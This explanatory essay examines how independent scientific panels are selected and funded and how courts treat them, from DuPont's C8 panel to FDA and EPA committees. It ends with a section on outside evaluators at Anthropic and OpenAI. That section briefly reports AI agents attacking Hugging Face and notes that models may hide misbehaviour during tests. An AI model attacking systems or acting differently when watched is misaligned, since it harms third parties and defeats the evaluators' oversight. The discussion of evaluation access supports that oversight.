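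DuPont lost the first three trials, including one it had selected itself. The juries awarded the plaintiffs $1.6 million, $5.6 million and $12.5 million, including punitive damages, according to LIDs' *Leach v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. & Related Cases*. Insurance Journal's *Fate of DuPont Chemical Lawsuits Rests on Wording in 2004 Pact* (2016) reports that when DuPont appealed against the first verdict, one of the judges asked what would stop the other 75,000 class members from suing on the basis of some new study if the company won its appeal.

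The court never ruled on that appeal. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled the cases for $670.7 million, an average of about $190,000 per case before legal fees.

Abbott, who had testicular cancer twice, sued later that year. A jury awarded him $40 million in 2020, and DuPont appealed. In December 2022 the appeals court upheld the verdict and Sargus's reading of the settlement. The judges disagreed about whether the first three verdicts could stop DuPont from denying negligence in later trials, not about that reading. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Thomas (2023), in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, objected that the company had lost its defence in many cases because of a few unrepresentative ones, an objection unrelated to the panel.

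### Whether anyone could repeat it

The panel took seven years, and people who fell ill in the meantime had to wait. Carla Bartlett, the first to go to trial, got her verdict in 2015, fourteen years after the original lawsuit. But part of the delay came from doing new research. If the panel had only reviewed the literature in 2005, it would have found no human studies of the chemical and ulcerative colitis, and would probably have found no link. Under the settlement, that finding would have permanently ended those claims. The wait was also less dangerous than it might have been, because DuPont had to pay for filtering the water without waiting for the results.

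Such a panel seems less likely to come about without a lawsuit. DuPont faced a class of 80,000 people and damaging internal documents, in a state whose courts let healthy people claim the cost of medical tests. If it had refused to settle, a local jury might have decided the same scientific question. The panel offered it a chance to end most of the claims at once. A company that nobody is suing would risk a finding against it and gain little beyond a better reputation.

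A judge can appoint neutral experts without the company's consent, as one did in litigation over breast implants, but that requires a lawsuit. In 2018 a plaintiff asked a federal court to make DuPont, 3M and other manufacturers pay for a panel on the wider PFAS family. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because he had not shown that these companies were responsible for the chemicals in his blood.

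The Chamber of Commerce warned in 2016 that after Sargus's rulings "no reasonable tort defendant" would send questions of causation to an independent panel again. The Chamber, which was arguing DuPont's side, also said in its brief that the parties could have written an exposure level into the definition of general causation but didn't. In a future agreement, a company worried about paying people with tiny exposures can ask for separate findings at low and high doses. Plaintiffs would presumably want something in return, such as the right to reopen a finding of no link if the science changes.

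## Four other panels on lead, vehicle exhaust, breast implants and flame retardants

The C8 panel was jointly appointed, was funded with company money that a neutral firm administered, and made findings that bound both sides, so its record can't show how much any one of these mattered. Four other American cases had different arrangements. The government chose a committee on leaded petrol without any recorded help from the industry. Vehicle makers and a regulator together approved the board of an institute that studies exhaust. A judge appointed a panel on breast implants, and a panel on flame retardants lost its chair after an industry complaint.

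### Leaded petrol, 1925 to 1926

In February 1923, American filling stations began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines knocking. Some workers who made and mixed the concentrated compound soon died of poisoning, including at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on whether the fuel also endangered drivers, garage workers and the public.

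The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven recognised authorities, pay for their investigation entirely out of public funds, and present the results at a public conference with labour represented. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), Cumming appointed six university scientists and the head of Minnesota's health board. Its account doesn't mention companies nominating, rejecting or objecting to members. But the industry took part in the conference that set the terms, where Robert Kehoe of Ethyl's laboratory presented research. The industry seems to have agreed to wait for the result without any say over who was appointed.

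The committee had about seven months and wanted evidence from people who used leaded petrol in ordinary life. Sales had stopped, but some users in Dayton and Cincinnati still had supplies. J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, and his team examined 134 men who drove vehicles running on leaded petrol or handled the fuel, 57 who did similar work with ordinary petrol, and 61 from two factories with a serious lead dust problem. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man belonged to.

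Drivers who used leaded petrol had no more lead in their stools than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it had somewhat more than those who handled ordinary petrol, and more of them had speckled red blood cells, a sign of absorbed lead. But the differences were small compared with the factory workers' results, and the team found no definite case of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided the authorities regulated it.

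The study could not support much more than that. Even if the fuel poisoned 2% of such men within two years, a sample of 134 would have about a one in fifteen chance of containing no cases. The sample also included no women, no children and nobody who had breathed the exhaust for decades.

The committee knew the study's limits and warned that the hazard might grow as more people used the fuel, and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a page in an online chemistry textbook, reports that the government ignored this advice. For the next four decades, most research on the subject came from Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded.

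The finding was not binding. A second conference adopted the report unanimously. Its participants included DuPont, Ethyl, the American Federation of Labor and Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons. The Public Health Service then drafted rules that each state could choose to adopt, including a limit of about one part tetraethyl lead to 1,300 parts petrol. Ethyl resumed selling the additive.

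Later research found that lead causes harm, especially to children's brains, at levels far below those that cause obvious poisoning. The US began to phase it out of petrol in the 1970s and banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996. The committee may have been right about what Leake's team could detect in 1925, but the country treated its provisional answer as final.

Keeping the industry away from the selection didn't prevent this. Ethyl had agreed to stay off the market only until the committee reported, so once sales resumed, the company lost nothing if the follow-up research never happened. If it could have sold the fuel only while an independent study continued, it would have had a reason to want the study.

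### The Health Effects Institute, from 1980

A permanent body with a secure income can do the kind of follow-up that the lead committee asked for. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study the effects of exhaust. The EPA and the industry pay equal shares of its core budget, and both must find its board acceptable. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate.

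The two sponsors approve the people who run the institute, but not the scientists who do each study. One committee of outside scientists chooses the research and another reviews the results. A vehicle maker would therefore have more trouble keeping an epidemiologist it disliked off a study than DuPont would have had keeping her off the C8 panel. But the C8 panel disbanded once it had reported, while the institute needs new funding every year. That funding does at least come from two sponsors with different interests.

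The institute's best-known test concerned fine particles, specks of pollution small enough to get deep into the lungs. In the 1990s two large studies, one by Harvard researchers in six cities and the other using American Cancer Society data, found that people in more polluted cities died sooner. The EPA relied heavily on both when it set its first standard for fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they gave the institute access instead, and it chose an outside team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to check the work.

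Krewski's team reported in 2000 that the data were of good quality and that it had got nearly the same results as the original researchers. The link between particles and deaths largely held when the team tried other methods of analysis and tested other possible explanations. But it also found a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide, and a weaker effect of particles among better-educated people.

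Critics could not easily accuse the EPA of buying this result, because the vehicle makers had paid as much as it had. If the EPA had commissioned the check alone, critics could have said it was judging its own work.

The reanalysis was only advice, and it didn't end the dispute. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same two studies. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that would have given less weight to research whose data were not available, but a court threw it out a few weeks later. The dispute may have continued partly because a limit on fine particles also affects power stations and factories, whose owners had no comparable say over the institute's board. A jointly accepted board is likely to reassure mainly the parties that accepted it.

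The scientific finding has held up well. Much larger studies have since found the same link, and in 2024 the EPA tightened its standard.

The partnership has also lasted. In the *2025 HEI Annual Report* (2025), the Health Effects Institute's president, Elena Craft, and its chairman, Richard Meserve, thank sponsors in both government and industry. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists an EPA award towards the institute's research plan for 2025 to 2030. The institute calls its research independent and impartial, as any such body would. It also confirmed evidence for a regulation that many companies were fighting, which is a better reason to believe the claim.

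### Silicone breast implants, 1996 to 1999

In the 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the gel had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, managed the pretrial stage of the federal cases, which numbered more than 27,000 by October 1999. He had four scientists assess the claim (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001, *Neutral Science Panels*).

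The parties' support for a panel changed over time. One manufacturer suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer thought it would be expensive and that new research would soon make its findings out of date. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began looking for experts of their own. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers feared that the manufacturers would overwhelm local lawyers in one court after another, so they asked Pointer for a single national panel. The manufacturers objected, mainly arguing that he had no power to appoint one, but he went ahead. By July 1997, a spokesman for the manufacturer Dow Corning was "all for it" and confident that the panel would find too little evidence against implants, according to Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997).

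A federal judge can appoint experts the parties agree on or choose others without their agreement, as Reisinger explains in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (1998). Pointer didn't let either side strike candidates. The parties could suggest experts and comment on which fields the panel should cover, but a selection panel of six outsiders proposed the names. The selection panel consisted of three doctors, a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with a law degree.

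The six spent half a year speaking to hundreds of scientists. They wanted scientists who had not studied implants, taken a side on them or had a significant relationship with a party. This ruled out many toxicologists, who had often worked for the manufacturers. One candidate claimed by phone to have no conflicts, then refused to sign a form confirming it and revealed that a manufacturer had paid a five-figure sum for testimony six months earlier. All four scientists who eventually served had turned the job down at least once.

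A rule against people who have taken public positions can favour either side. On the smoking committee, it probably excluded more scientists who believed in the hazard than scientists who doubted it. The reverse happened in Oregon, where another federal judge, Robert Jones, was choosing scientific advisers for about 70 implant cases. A prominent local rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants were unrelated to connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed the article. This disqualified all of them, so Jones appointed a rheumatologist from Seattle.

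Pointer's panel cost about $940,000. The federal courts paid $734,000 and the two sides split the rest. The two sides also paid nearly $1.2 million for two lawyers to represent the scientists.

In November 1998 the members, an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, reported that they had found no scientific basis for the claim that implants cause connective tissue disease or disrupt the immune system. Each wrote a separate chapter. They thought many of the existing studies were poor, so their finding partly reflected weak evidence.

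Three months later the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the members under oath and began to uncover dealings between the rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell, and the manufacturers. He had declared one manufacturer's $5,000 contribution to a conference, but not $500 from another. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a former implant maker, had paid him $750 to attend a meeting about other matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe*. A close colleague had accepted at least $200,000 to work for one of the company's subsidiaries. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel and withdraw its report.

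Pointer refused in April 1999, the day before the members were due to testify on video. He had deliberately left them free to deal with the manufacturers about anything except implants, because a complete ban would have put off many of the best-qualified academics. The form they had signed told them to report any changes to the selection panel, which no longer existed. Pointer concluded that Tugwell's work was unbiased. But he ruled that the contacts could give an appearance of bias, and he let the plaintiffs question Tugwell about them at length, despite objections from the scientists' lawyer.

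That seems a reasonable compromise. The payments were small, none of them concerned implants, and the other three members' chapters reached similar conclusions to Tugwell's. The failure was in the supervision. Six people had spent months checking the candidates for conflicts, but for more than two years afterwards nobody was assigned to check the members, and nobody had ever screened the colleagues who helped them.

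The report was not binding, so both sides could still call their own experts, and a jury could disbelieve the panel. But a judge decides which experts a jury may hear, and judges began citing the report when they excluded the plaintiffs' scientists. In one case, the judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. The judge then overturned the award for lack of reliable evidence. By October 1999, Pointer said, claims for connective tissue disease had dropped out of settlement talks, and settlements had shrunk as a result. The panel's video testimony, which he had meant to be its main product, still wasn't ready in March 2001.

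So an advisory finding can come close to binding one side. DuPont had accepted the risk that its panel would find against it in exchange for protection from other claims. The women suing over implants got no such protection, although their lawyers had asked for the panel.

The report has held up fairly well on the question it answered. The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, reached a similar conclusion in 1999. In 2018 researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center reported higher rates of some autoimmune diseases among women with implants, but the FDA thought their data too weak to support the finding. Regulators now recognise that implants, mostly those with a textured surface, can cause a rare lymphoma, but Pointer had not asked the panel about cancer.

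### The flame retardant decaBDE, 2007

Manufacturers used decaBDE, or deca, to make plastic television casings harder to ignite. In 2006 the EPA needed outside scientists to review its draft assessments of deca and three related chemicals. Its contractor, the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, suggested ten candidates, and the EPA approved nine. The contractor then chose five and made Deborah Rice, a toxicologist at Maine's public health agency, their chair. The industry had no formal part in the selection, and the EPA paid for the review.

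Rice had no power to impose a verdict. She told Congress that the reviewers didn't have to agree, and that her job was to make sure they discussed every scientific issue and everyone had a say (Rice 2008).

Before her appointment she filled in a form that asked whether she had made public statements or taken positions on the chemicals. She ticked "No" but disclosed elsewhere on the form that she had written a review of their health effects for Maine's legislature. On 15 February 2007 she testified to the legislature in support of banning deca. The next day the contractor asked all five reviewers whether anything had changed that might create a conflict of interest, and she replied that nothing had. The panel met on 22 February, and the EPA published each member's comments in March.

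In May the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, complained to the EPA that Rice was biased and asked it to disregard her views. In August the EPA removed her comments from the published report. The complaint was about her public statements on deca, but the EPA deleted her comments on all four chemicals, according to Chemistry World's *Letters reveal ACC pushed for 'biased' chairwoman of scientific panel to go*.

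The association had a point about disclosure. A newspaper had reported that Rice told legislators there was no question in her mind that deca should be eliminated, which is plainly a public position. The environmental group NRDC replied that her testimony was purely scientific and part of her job. That may be a good defence of the testimony, but it doesn't explain why she didn't mention it. A better excuse is that the contractor's email had asked "particularly" about financial changes, and she had none to report.

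The EPA's response is harder to defend. Bialek (2009) reviewed the episode for the agency's inspector general in *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review*. The EPA staff apparently considered only two options, doing nothing and deleting the comments. They never obtained a transcript of Rice's testimony. They found no evidence that she had influenced her colleagues, who had made many of the same points, so the deletion did not change the report's main conclusions. For three months, the published report did not mention the deletion. The EPA added a note in November, after another letter from the trade association.

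The EPA's explanations also varied. Officials told Bialek that the problem was her failure to disclose the testimony, but in the report's note the EPA cited a perceived "potential conflict of interest", and in a letter to Congress it mentioned a possible lack of impartiality. Bialek concluded that the EPA had broken no rule, because its handbook covered conflicts during selection but not complaints after a panel had met. He suggested that the agency set up a procedure for such complaints and keep a written record of its reasons.

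The association had no right to strike anybody from the panel, and the EPA could have turned it down. But the complaint worked like a strike, and it came at a much better time for the industry. A company that waits until the members publish their comments knows how they judged its product, and can object only to those who found against it.

This is a problem even if every complaint is well founded. A trade association has no reason to search old newspapers for an undisclosed statement by a reviewer who took its side. If an agency removes every member with a proven lapse, the panel will come to favour whoever can afford the most research into its members.

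An agency can limit this by setting a deadline for objections before the members submit their comments. If a serious conflict emerges later, the agency can leave the comments in the report and describe the conflict beside them. Pointer did something similar when he kept Tugwell's work and let the plaintiffs put the payments on the record. The EPA's handbook already suggested dealing with an appearance of bias through public disclosure at the start of a meeting.

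The deletion became a scandal after the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, obtained the letters and published them in *EPA axes panel chair*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated. The EPA had tried to protect the review from an appearance of bias, but it gave its critics evidence that the industry could edit a review.

Restrictions on deca went ahead anyway. Maine passed its ban in 2007, deca's main producers agreed in 2009 to stop selling it in the US, and in 2017 governments added it to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lasting pollutants. These decisions support Rice's view that deca should no longer be used, but they don't settle whether the EPA's estimates of a safe dose were right.

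### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who could approve or remove members | Who paid | Finding | Binding? | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Surgeon General, with no recorded industry say | Government | No good grounds for a ban at present | No | Badly, as a guide to long-term harm |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, for the board only | Both, equally | Confirmed the link between fine particles and deaths | No | Well |
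| Breast implants | Judge, advised by six outsiders | Mostly the courts, the rest split between the parties | No scientific basis for the claim that implants cause connective tissue disease | No, but judges relied on it | Fairly well |
| DecaBDE | EPA and its contractor; the EPA deleted the chair's comments after an industry complaint | EPA | Separate comments, no joint verdict | No | Producers withdrew the chemical |

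These cases are well documented largely because people fought over them in court, in Congress or in the press. Panels that worked quietly leave thinner records, so the table can't show how often any arrangement succeeds, but it can disprove some simple rules. The lead committee had public money and no industry veto, and its reassuring answer turned out badly. The Health Effects Institute took half its core funding from vehicle makers and confirmed evidence that exhaust fumes contribute to deaths. These cases don't show that joint approval made the difference, because the lead committee had seven months to study a new product, while Krewski's team could check years of data already collected by others.

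## Court rulings on panel membership and binding findings

The chemical industry got Deborah Rice's comments deleted by complaining to the EPA. If an agency rejects such a complaint, the industry can sue, and so can critics who think a panel favours the industry. In the US, both sides can invoke the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Act after learning that the White House budget office had been working closely with an advisory council made up entirely of business officials, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists v. EPA* (Kayatta, 2020), a federal appeals court's opinion. The Act covers groups that a statute, the president or an agency sets up to give the government advice, as long as at least one member is not a federal employee. It makes two demands about membership:

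- The committee must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it has to perform.
- Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the committee's advice.

Neither requirement gives an industry the right to approve panel members. An agency that let only the industry strike names would risk a lawsuit under both.

Whether a committee is balanced depends partly on its job. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld a committee that President Reagan had set up to find savings in federal programmes. Critics called it unbalanced, but Reagan had wanted advice from people who ran large private organisations, and the court accepted a membership that suited that purpose.

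### Why courts disagree about enforcing it

Nobody can sue under the Act directly, so challengers have to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review what agencies do. That law exempts decisions Congress left to an agency's discretion, including those where the statute is too vague to give a judge a standard to apply. Courts disagree about whether the Act's "fairly balanced" requirement is that vague.

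In 1989 three appeals judges took three different views of a challenge to the membership of a committee on microbes in food. Laurence Silberman thought the courts had no standard to apply, because the number of relevant viewpoints is almost infinite and choosing among them is a political judgement. Daniel Friedman thought courts could review the choice but found that the official had stayed within his wide discretion. Harry Edwards thought the challengers had a valid claim. Three years later the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), called the state of the law a "legal quagmire".

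Appeals courts have since ruled both ways on whether judges can enforce balance on advisory committees. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), public health groups wanted a representative on each of several industry committees that advise American trade negotiators. In a ruling it described as narrow, the court refused to intervene because it saw no reasoned way to decide whether one public health member would make a committee balanced. In the 2020 case, another appeals court held that judges can enforce at least the "outer boundaries" of balance. For example, a court could review an agency policy that allowed only people paid by a regulated business to serve.

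The 2020 view seems better, but a court applying it would catch only extreme cases. A judge can see that a panel of nine company toxicologists is unbalanced, but it is much harder to say whether a panel of five strict toxicologists and four lenient ones is unbalanced.

Challengers also need standing, which means showing that the agency's action has injured them or is about to. In 1977 an appeals court dismissed a senator's lawsuit over the National Petroleum Council, whose members all came from the oil industry, partly because he had not alleged that the government had acted on any of the council's recommendations. This requirement is a problem for anyone who challenges an advisory panel, because the government may ignore the panel's advice, in which case it injures nobody.

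### The FDA's tobacco committee

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco and told it to set up a committee of twelve scientific advisers. The nine voting members can't take money from a tobacco company while serving, or have taken any in the 18 months before. The other three represent manufacturers, small manufacturers and tobacco growers, and can't vote. Unlike in 1962, the industry could not keep anyone off the committee.

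The FDA considered nearly 100 nominees and announced the voting members in March 2010. Tobacco companies immediately objected to some of the members, and the FDA rejected the objections. Lorillard and R. J. Reynolds sued in February 2011, before the committee had finished its first task, a report on menthol cigarettes.

The committee adopted the final report that July. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that menthol cigarettes are more harmful than ordinary ones. But it concluded that menthol makes people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, and that taking menthol cigarettes off the market would benefit public health. It made no recommendation about what the FDA should do.

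The companies objected to three voting members who had worked for makers of quit-smoking products and had testified against tobacco companies in court.

| Member | Ties to makers of quitting aids | Pending tobacco cases in which he was due to testify, June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Neal Benowitz | Consulted for them while on the committee | 585 |
| Jack Henningfield | Consulted for them while on the committee, and part-owned a company developing a nicotine replacement product | 350 |
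| Jonathan Samet | Received research grants, one of them in 2010 | 2 |

The companies initially won in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Leon, 2014). The government's ethics official had concluded that even a total ban on menthol cigarettes would not predictably increase demand for quitting aids. Judge Richard Leon said this "defies common sense", since the committee's own report suggested that a ban would lead many smokers to try to quit. He also found that Benowitz and Henningfield had a financial reason to keep the report from undermining testimony they were due to give. He ruled that all three members at least appeared to have a conflict of interest and that their presence had "irrevocably tainted" the committee and its work. He ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the report.

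Leon's point about testimony is stronger than his point about quitting aids. A menthol ban would probably increase sales of nicotine patches, but that doesn't mean the patches' makers would pay these scientists for more advice. By contrast, a witness in hundreds of cases would find it awkward to sign a report that contradicted his testimony. But he might have signed the same report even if he had never been paid to testify, because he already believed what it said. Terry's 1962 rule against anyone who had taken a major public position would probably have excluded Benowitz and Henningfield without proof of a financial motive.

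Leon based his decision on conflicts of interest and did not rule on whether the committee was fairly balanced. Public Citizen, the consumer group that had brought the 1989 case, had argued that the Act doesn't allow courts to weigh experts' scientific views for balance. That limit seems sensible for a scientific panel, because otherwise a company could demand seats for people who reject well-established findings.

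An appeals court threw out the ruling in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Williams, 2016), because the companies lacked standing. They had claimed three injuries, and the court found each too remote:

- The report made harsher regulation more likely. But the FDA had issued no rule and only had to "consider" the report, and the companies could complain of bias if a rule ever came.
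- The three members had seen confidential company information. But the companies had no evidence that any of them had misused it, which would be a crime.
- The members could shape the report to support their own testimony. But the companies could point to only two cases that involved a menthol smoker, and Henningfield had said under oath that his testimony on menthol would be the same as before.

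The court lifted the ban on using the report without deciding whether the three members had unlawful conflicts. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the companies, had warned that the government's position would end all meaningful enforcement of the laws on impartial advice, according to its page on *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA*. That was an exaggeration, because a company can still challenge a regulation that relies on a biased report, though it may have to wait years for the regulation to be issued.

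The lawsuit kept the FDA from using the report for about eighteen months. Four committee members resigned or lost their seats after the 2014 ruling, according to Medical Xpress' *Court overturns tobacco company victory* (2016). The lawsuit did less to weaken the scientific case against menthol, because the FDA had concluded in its own 2013 review that menthol cigarettes pose a greater risk to public health than ordinary ones. The agency did not propose a ban until 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The lawsuit probably had little to do with that, because the FDA had been free to use the report since 2016.

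The tobacco industry had spared the members of the Surgeon General's committee, perhaps because it had helped screen them. But the companies also had more at stake this time, because the FDA, unlike the Surgeon General, could regulate cigarettes.

### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

An agency can also bias a panel with a general rule about who may serve. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, announced that nobody receiving an EPA research grant could sit on any of the agency's 22 advisory committees. He argued that scientists who take the agency's money might not advise it independently.

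That worry is reasonable, much like the one about arbitrators who hope for reappointment, but Pruitt applied it unevenly. He exempted grant holders who worked for state, local or tribal governments. Scientists paid by companies the EPA regulates faced no similar ban and only had to meet the ordinary ethics rules. The EPA's inspector general had reported in 2013 that the agency did not consider a research grant a financial conflict in itself. The committees also have no part in awarding the grants.

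Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up her role in a $3 million study of air pollution to stay on the EPA's clean air committee. The EPA removed another adviser from its Science Advisory Board after he refused to give up his grant for water quality research, Courthouse News reported. Sheppard and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, alleging that the rule requiring this choice disqualified thousands of researchers and that the number of industry-affiliated scientists on the board had tripled.

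Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) points out that competition for the grants is stiff, so the people who win them are likely to be leaders in their fields. The rule therefore had much the same effect as an industry striking scientists from a panel, without anyone having to name them.

Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In Sheppard's case, the appeals court held that the agency had to consider whether new limits on membership would increase the influence of special interests, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rule was lawful. A second appeals court found that the EPA had not rationally explained why it abandoned its earlier view that grant holders can give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants (*Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2020, Justia). A court in New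 York struck down the ban.

According to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, the New York ruling did not require the EPA to reopen any committee's membership. Members chosen under the rule could therefore stay. The courts were willing to demand better reasons from the agency but let it choose its advisers.

### When a finding can bind

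The US Constitution limits how far the government can let private people make binding decisions for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and representatives of the miners set working hours for the whole industry. Smaller producers would have had to obey their competitors, which the court called "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later, it upheld a revised law in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

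The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and telecoms companies have to pay into it. A private non-profit company, whose directors include people from the telecoms industry, estimates how much the fund will need, and the commission uses the estimate to set contributions. Opponents said that the commission approved the estimates without properly reviewing them. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the private company only gives advice and the commission makes the decision.

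An agency cannot let a private panel make the final decision about what other people must do, but it may not have to do much to keep that decision for itself. Under the FCC's rules, the proposed figures take effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. An agency could presumably follow an industry-approved panel's advice almost every time, as long as it kept a real power to refuse.

The parties to a contract have more freedom because they bind only themselves. DuPont, for example, agreed to accept the C8 panel's findings. Businesses routinely make such agreements through "expert determination", as when the buyer and seller of a company let an accountant settle the price. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, a leading English case, one side argued that the accountants had got a sales figure wrong. The Court of Appeal held both sides to the figure because the accountants had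 done what the contract required.

American courts likewise enforce most arbitration awards even if the arbitrator made a mistake, but undisclosed ties can be enough to overturn one. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the supposedly neutral member of a three-person panel had earned about $12,000 in consulting fees from one party over several years, and the other party didn't know. The Supreme Court set the award aside, although all three arbitrators had agreed on it and nobody had accused him of actual bias.

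The loser in that case had standing because the award bound it. The tobacco companies had a similar complaint about the finances of the panel members who judged them, but they could not get a final ruling on it because the FDA was free to ignore the panel's menthol report. A party that challenges a panel's members therefore has a better chance of being heard in court if the panel's findings are binding.

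### Advisers whom the government dismisses

The US health secretary appoints the members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, and industry has no formal power to choose them. The committee's recommendations are advisory, but Congress has tied other laws to them. The government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) explains that insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. A federal programme also uses the committee's list to decide which vaccines to buy for children.

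On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee, saying it had been plagued by conflicts of interest, and chose their replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced and that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and suspended the committee's votes, including one that had weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B.

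Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that the medical groups had standing partly because Kennedy had also removed them from the committee's working groups. Their removal was a more concrete injury than the tobacco companies could show.

The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained what legal authority he had to impose it. The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings. If a court stops a badly chosen committee from acting, the government may be left without one.

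Murphy had also asked both sides whether the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* meant that the Federal Advisory Committee Act no longer covered the vaccine committee. The plaintiffs said it did not. *Braidwood* concerned a different group of experts, whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments insurers must cover free of charge. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement because the health secretary can dismiss the experts at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. Their findings can therefore have legal force only because the secretary has this power over them, which also threatens their independence.

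Administrations of both parties have dismissed every member of the EPA's Science Advisory Board and its clean air committee. The Biden administration did so in March 2021, removing many members whom the previous administration had appointed. Two of the dismissed members sued, arguing that the new committees had nobody from industry, but a judge declined to block the committees. The Trump administration dismissed the members of both bodies in January 2025. Each administration said it was undoing the other's political interference.

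Keeping the industry out of the selection doesn't make a panel independent. A secretary who can dismiss every member has more power over a panel than a company that can strike two names from a list, and members who want to stay have a reason to please that secretary. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would reduce that pressure. Congress could probably give members of advisory panels such terms, but after *Braidwood* it would be harder to do so for panels whose findings are binding.

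### Company employees on FDA committees

In April 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would, where the law allowed, stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees. Those employees could still attend meetings and speak as members of the public.

The policy's ban on employees is narrower than it sounds. The industry representatives on these committees already had no vote. The voting members whose financial ties researchers have studied were mostly academics and doctors with consulting fees or grants, and the ban doesn't affect them. By law, the FDA's drug, medical device and tobacco committees must include someone who represents the industry's interests. The FDA can't abolish those seats by itself, though it could fill them with people who don't work for a company, such as retired executives.

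The policy also applies only to the FDA's formal committees. In 2025 the agency began holding separate "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. It picked the speakers without the public nominations and conflict screening it normally uses for its committees, and critics complained some panels were one-sided.

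## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers panels that advise the government, so it doesn't apply when an AI company invites outsiders to examine its models. The outsiders get whatever access and freedom they can negotiate. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for evaluators who would work inside the company. Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic gave its main evaluator wider access and more freedom to publish than OpenAI is known to have given any of its four.

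### The September pledges

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack caused alarm well beyond the AI field. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to stronger independent assessment in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on 12 September. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

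Until then, most evaluators had tested models from outside. They could see how a model answered their questions but little of how the company had trained it or what it did when the company's own staff used it. METR explained in June that a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have improved or may have learned to avoid getting caught, and that an evaluator needs deep access to internal systems to tell which.

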